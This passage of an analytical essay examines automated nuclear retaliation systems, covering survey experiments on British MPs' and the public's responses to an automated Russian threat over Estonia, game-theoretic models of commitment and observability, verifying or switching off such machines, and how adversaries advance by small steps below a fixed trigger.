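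In the first survey, 20 per cent of people "strongly opposed" crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would decide. With about 400 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly five points either way. Support for crossing the line differed less between the groups, at between 42 and 47 per cent in both, so part of the effect was probably that people who already had doubts about intervening became more strongly opposed.

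Schwartz and Horowitz thought the sentence about a computer making the final decision might have exaggerated the effect, since a real system could include an override. In the second survey, they removed it and the matching sentence about Putin. People still found the automated threat more credible and more prone to accidents. They were also less willing to cross the line, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

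In a War on the Rocks essay, Schwartz and Horowitz give the public's increase in belief as over 13 points instead of 12.3. The essay mentions a sample of more than 1,000 citizens, so the higher figure may come from the second survey. They call the changes "meaningful but modest".

They had also expected automation to make the British public feel more threatened, more willing to spend on defence and less willing to disarm. It had no significant effect on any of these, probably because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed the answers close to their limits. In the first survey, explicit threats, automated or not, had all three effects compared with Putin's vague warning. A government that moves from vague warnings to an automated threat would therefore probably provoke these reactions, but mainly because it had made an explicit nuclear threat.

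### The MPs' answers

The polling company YouGov surveyed the MPs, using the milder wording from the second public survey. Labour members made up 67 per cent of the sample and 61 per cent of all MPs, so the sample was fairly representative by party. Because the sample was small, each MP read both explicit threats, in random order. Comparing each person's two answers gives more precise results than comparing two small groups. However, some MPs may have wanted to look consistent, which would have hidden part of any effect.

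On average, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent if Putin made the decision and 39.1 per cent if the response was automated. Those figures are lower than the public's, but still very high for an event that could destroy much of Britain. Yet MPs who accepted the premise that the machine was definitely on and would definitely launch if NATO attacked should have put the chance in the automated case close to 100 per cent. They seem to have assumed that the machine might fail, Putin might stop it or the intelligence might be wrong.

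Even so, automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, a net change of ten or eleven people in a sample of 117. If automation had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in fifty. But Schwartz and Horowitz compared three outcomes, and the chance of at least one such result in three independent comparisons is about one in 17. The effect may well be real, but a sample this small leaves its size very uncertain. The result is compatible with a true difference of anything from one or two points to about 16.

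How much automation matters also depends on the measure. On the seven-point scale, replacing the vague warning with an explicit threat under human control moved MPs 0.39 points towards backing down, and automation moved them a further 0.18. Compared with the vague warning, the automated threat also reduced the share of MPs who supported crossing the line by 13.3 percentage points, about nine of which came from automation. Automation's effect is therefore about half that of explicitness on the scale, but about twice as large when measured by the share in support. The nine-point drop probably arises because some MPs were near the middle of the scale, where a small shift was enough to end their support.

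### Why MPs might back down without believing the threat more

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. One is that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any finite sacrifice belief requires. An MP who feared an almost unlimited disaster might accept the limited harm of abandoning Estonia.

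But the wager does not explain the difference between the two threats. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, so if a possible nuclear war outweighs everything else, they should have backed down in both.

Being unsure of the chance of retaliation changes an MP's decision only if the MP dislikes unknown odds more than known ones. In the crisis game, with NATO as the challenger, a 39 per cent chance of retaliation makes attacking worth 10 − 110 × 0.39, or about −33. If an MP instead thinks the chance is equally likely to be 9 or 69 per cent, the average is still 39 per cent and attacking is still worth about −33. Many people do dislike unknown odds more, but the survey did not ask MPs how confident they were.

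The other explanation is that MPs thought a retreat would be easier to defend to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. This assumes that MPs care about public opinion in nuclear crises, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) asked British parliamentarians and British and American officials to imagine advising their national leader, and varied how strongly the public supported using nuclear weapons. In a scenario where Iran had attacked the country's troops with chemical weapons, participants were significantly more willing to support a nuclear strike if the public backed one. In a scenario where North Korea had carried out a nuclear attack, public opinion made no significant difference to the parliamentarians.

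Estonia does not closely match either case, because the MPs were deciding whether to use conventional weapons and risk a nuclear reply. So the explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test, such as telling some MPs that voters would blame them for retreating even from a machine.

Smetana and colleagues also found that participants considered an Indian nuclear threat against Pakistan more credible if the Indian public supported it. This makes it less likely that politicians have fixed views about whether a foreign leader would use nuclear weapons. New information can change their estimates, but learning that a machine was in control apparently did not change them much.

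MPs may also have expected a machine to do more damage. The credibility question covered only the chance that at least one nuclear weapon would be used. An MP could think that a first launch was equally likely in both cases but that a computer would be more likely to keep firing. If this raised NATO's loss in the game from 100 to 130, attacking at a 39 per cent chance of retaliation would be worth about −45 instead of −33. An MP who valued abandoning Estonia at −40 would then defy Putin but give in to the machine, without thinking a launch any more likely.

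Automation also seems to have affected the public's answers in ways other than making the threat more credible. In the first survey, the increase in credibility accounted for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line, though estimates of this kind rest on strong assumptions.

### Fear of the response and fear of an accident

Fear of an accident is an obvious possible explanation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear could help the threatening state by making its target more anxious to back down. But they asked about accidents that could happen even if NATO did nothing to provoke a launch, and backing down might not protect NATO from those.

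The MPs' average answers make it possible to compare the danger of crossing the line with the danger of staying behind it.

| | Putin decides | Automated response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of nuclear use by mistake if it does not | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Extra danger from crossing the line | 12.2 points | 10.9 points |

If MPs meant these figures literally, automation gave them slightly less reason to back down, because staying out of Estonia seemed nearly as dangerous as going in. The change is too small to mean much. The public's answers followed the same pattern, but with larger changes. In the first survey, automation made crossing the line seem about 12 points more dangerous and staying behind it about 13 points more dangerous, so someone who compared the two risks would have had no additional reason to back down.

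People probably didn't compare them so carefully. Some may have assumed that Russia would switch the machine off once NATO agreed to stay out, so that giving in would end the risk of an accident. Others may just have found the automated scenario more frightening and been less willing to get involved.

Fear of accidents could also have inflated the measure of credibility, because the question about crossing the line did not distinguish a deliberate response from a malfunction. Suppose a respondent sees a 50 per cent chance of a deliberate response with or without automation, but thinks automation raises the separate risk of an accident from 20 to 33 per cent. The total chance of nuclear use then rises from 60 to 66.5 per cent. That is about half the increase found in the first survey, even though the respondent thinks a deliberate response is no more likely than before.

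### How well ordinary words bind leaders

Automation is supposed to commit a leader more firmly than a promise does, so its value depends partly on how weakly promises bind leaders. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2000 that even vague nuclear threats create a "commitment trap", in which a president who has hinted at nuclear retaliation may feel forced to carry it out to avoid losing face.

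Schwartz and Horowitz cite an American survey experiment that tested this argument. About 1,000 people read about a fictional American president who made no threat, promised a devastating response with all military options on the table, or explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. In the scenario, North Korea then used chemical weapons on the Japanese island of Okinawa, killing American troops and Japanese civilians, and the president retaliated with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

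When the leader used conventional weapons, the explicit threat lowered his approval compared with making no threat, but the vague threat did not. After a vague threat, people disapproved more if he used nuclear weapons than if he didn't, which is the opposite of what the commitment trap requires. Neither threat made people more likely to want a nuclear strike.

Vague words therefore seem to bind a president very little, at least with American voters. Explicit words bind him somewhat more, but a loss of approval in a survey is far from the penalty of more than 80 points that would make the defender in the crisis game retaliate. However, the fictional president always retaliated with conventional weapons, which many voters might accept as keeping his word, and a leader who did not respond at all might suffer more. A leader could also act on a mistaken belief in the trap.

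In Britain, Putin's explicit threats were more credible than his vague warning. The share of the public who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 to 56 per cent in the first survey. Among MPs, the explicit threat under human control raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about four points, and automating it added less than one. The change of wording therefore seems to have affected MPs more than automation did. But the explicit threats also came with confirmation from intelligence agencies that Putin had issued the order, which may have mattered more than the wording. Testing the same explicit threat without the confirmation would help separate the two effects.

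### What the surveys leave open

In the scenario, the intelligence agencies confirmed that the machine existed and was on. Persuading an adversary of this may be the biggest obstacle for a real government, but Schwartz and Horowitz deliberately left it out to compare strong versions of both threats. The results therefore apply to a target with good evidence of a working system. An announcement alone might have much less effect.

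The two versions also differed in more than who would make the decision. The automated one included an additional public announcement by Putin, a description of how Russia would detect an attack, and the words "artificial intelligence". Any of these could have made the threat seem more serious. In a fairer comparison, the other version would have Putin announce a standing order to his officers in equally detailed language, with the same sensors and trigger.

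All three surveys used one crisis, one aggressor and one target country. Because the Estonian threat mixes deterrence with compellence, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that later experiments separate the two. Reactions might also differ if the automated threat came from a country defending its own territory. Such a country would have more at stake, which would make its threat easier to believe even without automation, so automating it could add less.

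The respondents were also answering a questionnaire rather than deciding in a crisis. They had no allies calling them, no classified briefings and no responsibility for the result. Leaders in a real crisis might be more cautious because people would die, or more defiant because they had already promised to defend Estonia. Most MPs would not make the decision themselves. Their views and the public's would still matter to a prime minister who needed political support, but a nine-point change in either would not necessarily change what the government did.

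### An experiment that would separate the two fears

A better experiment would tell respondents the risks instead of asking them to guess. It would vary the chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line, and separately the chance that Russia uses one by mistake if NATO stays out. Intelligence agencies could supply the figures, which respondents would have to take as given.

| Version | Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Chance of nuclear use if NATO stays out | Danger avoided by staying out |
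|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable trigger, few accidents | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
| Reliable trigger, frequent accidents | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
| Unreliable trigger, few accidents | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Unreliable trigger, frequent accidents | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

If people back down because they believe the machine will respond, they should be much more willing to stay out when the chance of a response is 80 per cent than when it is 40. A higher risk of accidents should make them less willing, because staying out would protect them less. If they instead back down from a general fear of the machine, a higher risk of accidents should make them more willing to stay out. The text shown to respondents would have to specify that the system stays on whatever NATO does, or they might assume that giving in would end the danger.

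Half the respondents in each group should read that Russian officers control the weapons, and the other half that a computer does, with the same probabilities in both versions. If people still give in more readily when the computer is in control, neither belief that Russia would respond nor fear of accidents can explain the difference. Follow-up questions could cover how many weapons respondents expected Russia to fire, how sure they were of the stated probabilities, and whether they thought voters would forgive a retreat.

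This would need nearly 4,000 people, about 480 in each group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a nine-point difference between any two groups. The House of Commons has only 650 members, so each MP would again have to read several versions.

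## Can an adversary verify the machine, and can its owner switch it off?

Outside a survey, a government would have to persuade its adversary that the machine was on and that nobody could switch it off. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) credit Schelling with both requirements.

The simplest failure is a machine the adversary doesn't know about, like the one in *Dr. Strangelove*. The challenger attacks as if the machine didn't exist, and the owner gets −100 instead of −20. A secret machine is therefore worse for its owner than no machine, at least as a way to make threats credible. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret. Announcing the machine solves the problem only if the adversary believes the announcement.

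### Why software is hard to prove and easy to undo

When a driver in a game of chicken throws the steering wheel onto the road, both drivers can see it, and nobody can refit it in time. A commitment made in software is harder to see and easier to reverse. A missile that needs human approval to launch can sit in the same silo, with the same cables, as one that doesn't. The difference may be one setting in a program, which a satellite can't detect even though it can count the silos. The owner can change that setting in seconds, inside a building no foreigner enters, and change it back just as quickly.

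People who want to ban such systems also face the problem of verification. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* quotes Horowitz's view that arms control for autonomous weapons would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques". Schwartz and Horowitz favour a treaty against automated nuclear launch but expect compliance to be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. A government would probably find it as hard to prove that it has such a system as to prove that it doesn't.

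Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could demonstrate or test its system. If it invited foreign observers, fed the sensors a simulated attack and let the computer launch an unarmed missile, the observers would learn that the system could work, provided they were sure that no person had launched the missile. They still would not know whether the system was connected to armed missiles or whether it stayed on after the test.

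The owner could instead hand over the source code, the instructions the programmers wrote. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are highly unlikely to do this, because an enemy might discover a weakness. For example, if the code showed that three of five sensors had to agree before a launch, the enemy would know it needed to blind only three. The enemy still wouldn't know whether the code it had read was the code in use.

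### Bagwell's problem

The machine can lose far more than 5 per cent of its value even if spies are right about it 95 per cent of the time. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, illustrated the problem with two firms. A firm that commits itself to high output can push its rival to produce less, but only if the rival sees the commitment. Bagwell concluded that the advantage disappears if there is "even a slight amount of noise" in what the rival sees.

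To see why, suppose that in the crisis game, running the machine lowers its owner's payoff by 1 point because of the risk of an accident. The owner decides whether to switch it on, and the adversary gets a reading, "on" or "off", before deciding whether to attack. Each cell gives the owner's payoff first.

| | Adversary holds back | Adversary attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine on** | −1, 0 | −101, −100 |
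| **Machine off** | 0, 0 | −20, +10 |

If the adversary always reads the switch correctly, the owner turns the machine on, the adversary holds back, and the owner's payoff is −1. In a second case, the adversary reads the switch correctly 95 per cent of the time, whether it is on or off.

Suppose the adversary is certain that the machine is on. It will treat any "off" reading as a mistake and hold back. The owner can then switch the machine off, save the point and still be safe, so the adversary's certainty would be misplaced. Suppose instead that the adversary is certain that the machine is off. It will treat any "on" reading as a mistake and attack. An owner who expects this will leave the machine off, because −20 is better than −101. Only this second set of expectations is consistent, so if neither side acts at random, the owner leaves the machine off, is attacked and gets −20. This happens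 even though the adversary's intelligence is very good, and it would still happen if that intelligence were 99.9 per cent accurate.

The result holds only if leaving the machine on lowers the owner's payoff, though a hundredth of a point is enough. If the machine were free and perfectly safe, the owner would gain nothing by secretly switching it off, but no automated nuclear system is perfectly safe.

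### The reply by van Damme and Hurkens

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which a player chooses each action with some probability. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. (In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.)

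In the crisis game, let *x* be the probability that the machine is on. The adversary always holds back after an "on" reading, and attacks with probability *a* after an "off" reading. It will sometimes attack and sometimes hold back only if both are worth the same to it, which happens when the chance that the machine is on, given an "off" reading, is exactly one in eleven:

0.05*x* / (0.05*x* + 0.95(1 − *x*)) = 1/11.

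This gives *x* = 0.655, so the machine is on about 66 per cent of the time. The owner must also be indifferent between having it on and off. With the machine on, the owner loses 1 point for certain and another 100 if the adversary misreads the machine and attacks, so its expected payoff is −1 − 5*a*. With the machine off, its expected payoff is −20 × 0.95*a*, or −19*a*. These payoffs are equal when *a* is 1/14, or about 7 per cent, which gives the owner about −1.36. That is slightly worse than the −1 it would get with perfect observation, and far better than −20.

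No government would leave control of its nuclear forces to chance, so the 66 per cent is more naturally read as the adversary's estimate of how likely the machine is to be on. Owners switch their machines on and off for reasons outsiders cannot see, such as maintenance, a recent false alarm or a nervous leader, so the adversary knows only roughly how often the machine is running.

How often the adversary attacks depends heavily on the accuracy of the reading. If the reading is right with probability *r*, the adversary attacks after an "off" reading with probability 1/(120*r* − 100).

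| Accuracy of the reading | How often the machine is on | Attacks after an "off" reading | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Always | No such readings | −1 |
| 99% | 91% | 5% | −1.05 |
| 95% | 66% | 7% | −1.36 |
| 90% | 47% | 12.5% | −2.25 |
| 85% | 36% | 50% | −8.50 |
| 80% | Never | 100% | −20 |

Below about 84 per cent, this equilibrium does not exist. A real machine would then fail to deter so often that the owner would do better without it. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, found a similar limit in a version of Bagwell's own example, where frequent commitment is possible only if the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time. (He found it at the other extreme too, since a signal that is almost always wrong is just as informative.)

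Both games also have a third equilibrium, in which commitment is rare. In the crisis game, the machine is on about 0.5% of the time and the owner's payoff is about −19.1, hardly better than in Bagwell's equilibrium.

### Which outcome is more likely?

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection selects the one with frequent commitment. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, instead studied what happens when large numbers of players learn by experience or imitation. In most of the learning processes they studied, players could settle on the outcome without commitment, and in typical cases they always did in the long run, even when the noise was tiny. That outcome is hard to leave because, once the adversary ignores its readings and the owner leaves the machine off, whichever side changes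 first does worse.

Huck and Müller tested the question on students in Berlin. Each version of their experiment had 20 leaders, who chose whether to commit, and 20 followers, who received a signal about what the leader had done. The signal was always right in one version, wrong 1 per cent of the time in another, and wrong 10 per cent of the time in the third. Players drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether a signal would be wrong.

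In the first round, 15 of the 20 leaders committed when the signal was perfect, 13 when it was wrong 1 per cent of the time, and 7 when it was wrong 10 per cent of the time. By the fifth round, the number had risen to 19 with 1 per cent error and 14 with 10 per cent. Huck and Müller concluded that experienced players do not behave as Bagwell predicted. This is fairly good news for commitment, but the first round is probably the better comparison, because a government cannot practise nuclear crises and learn from the outcomes. In that round, a 10 per cent error rate roughly halved the number of leaders who committed.

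Intelligence also costs money. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to see the leader's choice, both sides get the same payoffs as if the choice were invisible. An adversary who is already sure that the machine exists won't pay for spies to check, so the owner has no reason to pay for the machine. But the same article finds that commitment regains its value if players are somewhat less than fully rational, as it seems safe to assume governments are.

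### How a modest belief can be enough

Michael Horowitz discussed this kind of uncertainty in "When Speed Kills" (2019), an article on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Grauer's summary in *Article Review 137* (2020), Horowitz argued that the speed of these weapons could tempt states to strike first in a crisis. But states might also hesitate, because they could not be sure how well their own weapons would work or what rules the adversary had programmed into its weapons. Uncertainty about the rules can therefore help to deter an attack, but Schwartz and Horowitz, citing the same article, grant that doubt about whether the system is on could weaken an automated threat.

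The 2026 reply is that an adversary does not need to be certain the machine is on. In the original crisis game, a one-in-eleven chance is enough. This does not directly answer Bagwell, because in his outcome the adversary is certain the machine is off and no observation can change that belief.

A very small doubt can undo that outcome, though. Suppose that 6 governments in 1,000 would run the machine whatever the adversary did, perhaps because they feared decapitation, and that the adversary expects all the others to leave it off. After an "on" reading that is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that the machine is really on is

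(0.006 × 0.95) / (0.006 × 0.95 + 0.994 × 0.05) ≈ 10 per cent.

That is just enough to make the adversary hold back. An ordinary government now does better by switching its machine on. It would expect −6 with the machine on, because the adversary would misread the machine and attack one time in twenty, and −19 with it off. The adversary is then wrong to expect ordinary governments to leave their machines off, and the only equilibrium left has the machine on 66 per cent of the time. Oechssler and Schlag mention a similar result by Adolph (1996), who found that commitment recovers if players sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their choices.

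Schwartz and Horowitz's reply is stronger than it first looks, because the adversary's initial belief can be far below one in eleven. But the calculation holds only if the owner cannot fake the reading.

### Telling a machine from a bluff

A government that can get the benefit of a machine by pretending to have one has little reason to accept the risk of a real one. Suppose the adversary holds back whenever it sees "on" and attacks whenever it sees "off". A real machine is worth −6 to its owner, as before. A bluff that looks real with probability *s* is worth −20(1 − *s*), which is better than −6 when *s* exceeds 70 per cent.

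If the adversary's only evidence is an announcement, it holds back as long as there are fewer than ten bluffers for every real machine. But when an announcement alone is enough to deter the adversary, governments with real machines can switch them off to avoid the risk of an accident and keep announcing them. The number of real machines then falls until the adversary stops believing any announcement. Announcements can keep working only if some governments want the machine for another reason, or if the adversary also has evidence that is harder to fake.

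Schwartz and Horowitz think a leader's public statement may be one kind of evidence, because it puts the leader's reputation at stake. If a government is caught lying, others will doubt its later claims, while a truthful threat may make its next one more credible. Suppose a bluffer that is exposed loses 50 points on top of the 20 it loses in the attack. A successful bluff saves 20, so bluffing is worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. That chance may well be low, because a successful bluff prevents the attack that would reveal whether the machine exists.

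Schwartz and Horowitz add that private statements to the target can also increase credibility. But a private statement puts less of the leader's reputation at risk, because fewer people would see the leader caught out.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an adversary is more likely to believe a government's claim to have such a machine if the government is losing a war and may be ready to gamble, or if it is an autocracy known to distrust its own army. When little is at stake, the claim is probably false, because hardly anyone would accept the risks of a real machine. High stakes make a real machine more plausible, but they also make a bluff more plausible. Recent progress in AI has a similar effect, because it has made the claim technically believable whether the government is honest or bluffing.

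Intelligence from spies and intercepted messages seems the best evidence that the machine works, because the owner does not control all of it. A working system needs maintenance schedules, orders to crews and repairs to sensors, and some officers will complain about it. A bluffer would have to fake all this or deceive its own forces. But an owner who wants to be believed wants this secret to leak, so the adversary's analysts will wonder whether the owner arranged the leak.

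The strength of evidence needed depends on the challenger. If the adversary initially gives a 5 per cent chance that the machine is real, evidence that a real owner is about twice as likely to produce as a bluffer raises that chance to one in eleven. Many kinds of evidence could be that strong. The desperate challenger of the earlier calculations, who attacks unless the chance of retaliation is above 64 per cent, would need evidence that a real owner is about 33 times as likely to produce as a bluffer. A speech could hardly provide evidence that strong, and perhaps only a very well-placed spy could.

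### The hidden off switch

Even an adversary who knows that the machine is on may suspect that the owner can still stop it. The owner has two reasons to want a hidden off switch. It could stop a launch after a false alarm, which reduces the expected loss from running the machine. After a real attack, it would also let the owner concede and get a payoff of −20 instead of −100.

The second use weakens the threat. If the adversary puts the chance of a hidden switch at *h* and assumes the owner would use it, it expects retaliation with probability 1 − *h*. With the original payoffs, the threat still works as long as *h* is below 91 per cent, so a mild suspicion does little harm. Against the desperate challenger, it works only if *h* is below 36 per cent.

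However, the adversary has good reason to put *h* close to 100 per cent. The owner is better off with an off switch whatever the adversary believes, so a sensible owner would install one, and the adversary cannot see inside the machine to check. Bagwell's problem therefore applies to the off switch as it does to the machine.

An owner could try to build a machine that is hard to stop after a real attack but not after a false alarm.

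| Design | After a false alarm | After a real attack | What the adversary has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown with a veto | The owner can stop the launch | The owner can also stop it | The owner would not use the veto |
| Switch-off that takes 30 days | The machine launches | The machine launches | There is no faster way to stop it |
| Split keys | Several people can stop it if they all agree | They may not all agree | The key holders really are independent |
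| Sealed machine with no way in | The machine launches | The machine launches | There is no hidden cable or receiver |

A countdown gives people time to check the sensors, but it also gives a leader time to reconsider, so a machine with a countdown still has a human on the loop. A delay on the off switch is more promising. If switching off takes 30 days, the owner can get rid of a machine it regrets building, but not in the middle of a two-week crisis. At a rate of one false launch per century, the risk of a false launch during those 30 days is about 0.08 per cent, though it could be much higher in a tense month.

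With split keys, several people must act together to stop the machine. Suppose there are three key holders who decide independently. Each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to concede after a real attack, and a 95 per cent chance of recognising a false alarm. The chance of retaliation after a real attack is then 49 per cent, but about one false alarm in seven starts a war. With a single key holder, only one false alarm in twenty would start a war, and the chance of retaliation would still be 20 per cent, which is enough to deter the challenger with the original payoffs. The extra keys are therefore worth having only against a challenger who is harder to deter. They also make no difference if all three people obey the same president, who can order them to turn their keys.

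Sealing the machine underground, as Kahn imagined, comes closest to ensuring that its owner can't switch it off. But any connection that lets engineers repair the machine also gives them a way to switch it off. If the designers of a sealed machine had overlooked something like the rising moon, nobody could correct the mistake. The machine would also become less reliable as its sensors aged and other countries built missiles that its designers had never seen.

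### Programs that read each other

In theory, software could make commitments easier to verify. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described what he called program equilibrium, in which players submit programs to act for them and each program can read the other's code before acting.

His idea solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. Two such programs cooperate. If one player changes their program to exploit the other, the programs no longer match, and the other player's program betrays. Neither player can gain by changing their program, so cooperation is stable even if they play only once.

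The same arrangement would remove the noise from the crisis game. The defender would submit a program that retaliated after any attack, and could not change it afterwards. The challenger's program would read it without error and not attack.

All this assumes that a trustworthy computer runs exactly the programs the players submitted. Rival militaries have no such computer, so each would have to trust the other's account of what its machines were running. A government could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could use this to check a copy they were given, but it would not show that the same program controlled the missiles. To check that, they would need access to the launch computers, and the owner would fear that they would sabotage the system or learn how to defeat it.

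Predicting what a program will do from its code can also be difficult. Rival states would not use identical programs, so they could not rely on the easy check of comparing the two texts letter by letter. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can predict the behaviour of every possible program. An analyst could probably understand a short list of fixed rules, but not the billions of numbers in a learned model.

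The behaviour of an automated retaliation system also depends on more than its code. The owner could show the adversary the real program, leave it unchanged, and then unplug the sensors.

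## Getting around a fixed trigger by small steps

An adversary that is sure the machine is on and nobody can switch it off may still get what it wants by staying below the trigger. Five nuclear explosions would set off Kahn's Doomsday Machine, so an enemy that stopped at four would be safe from it. Probably nobody would test that rule so literally, but many of the things governments quarrel over, such as islands and border posts, are easy to take a little at a time.

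### Salami tactics

In the late 1940s the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term at least that far back. Schelling thought a child must have invented the method. A child told not to go in the water will sit on the bank with his feet in it, then stand up, then wade. No single step seems worth a fight, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

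Schelling wrote that every commitment has "some threshold below which the commitment is just not operative". No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. But the threshold is usually unclear, which gives a human defender some protection, because the adversary may misjudge where it lies. Schelling thought the Korean War might have begun as an incident that its planners hoped was too small for the United States to answer.

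A programmed response lacks this protection. It needs a trigger that sensors can measure, and anything below that trigger is in effect permitted. Some kinds of pressure are hard to measure. Schelling noted that a blockade does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so there is no obvious moment for a machine to respond. A rule could set a limit of thirty days, but the blockading side could then let one convoy through on the twenty-ninth to restart the count.

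### How states work around red lines

A slice is usually a fait accompli, a limited gain that one side takes without permission, hoping the other will put up with it. The political scientist Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares it to a robber who grabs a man's wallet and bets that the man won't attack to get it back. Unlike a robber who demands the wallet, he doesn't have to make a believable threat.

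Altman counted 112 land grabs of this kind between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). Maass cites Altman's finding that states have gained territory this way about nine times as often as by coercive threats. Of the 36 island seizures since 1918 that Altman listed in 2018, only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 36.

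*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman's (2015) dissertation, describes crises as contests in which one side draws red lines and the other looks for ways to advance without openly firing across them. Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, meaning an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all disputed land that is grey, but he also found that grabs in such places were less likely to provoke war.

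Advancing by small steps is still risky, though. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, miscalculated faits accomplis have sparked many of the wars since 1945. None of the defenders in these cases had a machine that would retaliate automatically, and an aggressor might be more cautious when facing one.

Not every seizure of territory is a calculated small step. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that since 1945 people have more often seized territory to be seen doing so, often because of officers' career incentives. This is a problem for a state that relies on automated retaliation. A captain who lands on an island to win promotion may not be thinking about what a nuclear war would do to his country, and sensors can't distinguish his landing from one his government ordered.

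### Ten districts

Suppose the challenger's prize in the crisis game, worth 10, consists of ten districts worth 1 each. The defender loses 2 for each district taken, or 20 for all ten. Its machine starts a war, in which each side loses 100, whenever it detects a single seizure of three or more districts. The challenger takes two districts at a time, waiting between seizures. After five seizures it has all ten, and the defender has lost 20, the same as it would have without the machine.

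Lowering the trigger to one district would stop an attacker from taking districts one at a time, but any false report of a seizure would then start a war. Suppose a lost patrol or faulty sensor makes the machine falsely record a one-district seizure about once every five years.

The machine could instead add up the districts taken and respond when the total reaches three. The challenger can then take only two without triggering a response, but false reports also count towards the total. If they arrive independently, the chance of three or more false reports within ten years is about 32 per cent. Once the challenger has taken two districts, a single false report is enough to trigger a response, and the chance of war over the next ten years is 86 per cent, even if the challenger never intends to take another.

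Restarting the count each January would make accidents much rarer, but the challenger could then take two districts a year without triggering retaliation. The owner could let an official remove false reports from the total, but that official could also remove real ones, which would give the government a way to switch the system off.

| Rule | What the challenger can take | Chance of war within ten years from false reports alone |
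|---|---|---|
| Respond to a single seizure of three or more | Everything, in five moves | None, if each report shows only one district |
| Respond when the total reaches three | Two districts | 32% |
| The same, but restart the count each year | Everything, in about five years | 1% |
| Respond to each district with a probability of 1 in 101 | Any number, at a risk of about 1% each | 2% |

### A random response to each slice

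The last rule in the table resembles Schelling's suggestion that if a country cannot have fully reliable tripwires, "an occasional booby trap placed at random" may serve much the same purpose in the long run.

Let *t* be the probability that the machine starts a war when the challenger takes a district. Taking the district is then worth (1 − *t*) − 100*t*, or 1 − 101*t*, which is negative once *t* exceeds 1/101. A chance of just under 1 per cent therefore protects a single district. A challenger who took all ten anyway would run a total risk of war of 1 − (100/101)¹⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. That is close to the 9 per cent that deters an attack on the whole prize in the original game, because the machine spreads much the same danger over ten steps.

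The machine has to make a separate draw for each district. If it made one draw for each seizure, whatever its size, the challenger could take all ten districts at once at a 1 per cent risk.

Like brinkmanship, a rule like this is appealing because the danger is roughly in proportion to what is at stake. A 1 per cent chance of war is an expected loss of about 1 point for the defender, and a district is worth 2, so even a calm defender might accept that risk if it would save the next district.

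Still, a government seems unlikely to build such a machine. Its leaders would have to agree in advance that an unlucky draw over a fishing village could destroy their country. False reports would also give the machine about a 9 per cent chance of starting a war within fifty years. Even if it deterred the challenger perfectly, it would be worth having only if the defender otherwise had nearly a 50 per cent chance of losing all ten districts in that time. A government that wants to create a small risk can instead send a warship and try to call it back if things go wrong.

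The challenger would also struggle to tell this machine from one with a fixed trigger. Each time it took a district, the random machine would do nothing 99 per cent of the time, and a machine with a fixed trigger of three would never do anything. If the challenger initially thought the two equally likely, then after taking all ten districts without a war it would still put the chance that the machine was random at about 48 per cent. The owner would therefore have to prove what probability was in the software, which is even harder than proving that the machine is on. If the challenger continued to think the two equally likely, *t* would have to be about 2 per cent, and taking all ten districts would then carry an 18 per cent risk of war if the machine was in fact random.

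### Probing and secret triggers

Governments probe commitments that depend on human decisions. In Schelling's account, a country stops a convoy or flies over a border, and calls it an accident if it meets resistance. If nobody objects, it continues, and the trespass becomes a precedent. Maass adds that an aggressor can learn about its rival's interests even from a failed seizure. But if a probe triggers an automated nuclear response, anything the aggressor learns comes too late to be of much use, and an apology will not stop the response. A careful adversary would therefore start with the smallest step available and enlarge it slowly.

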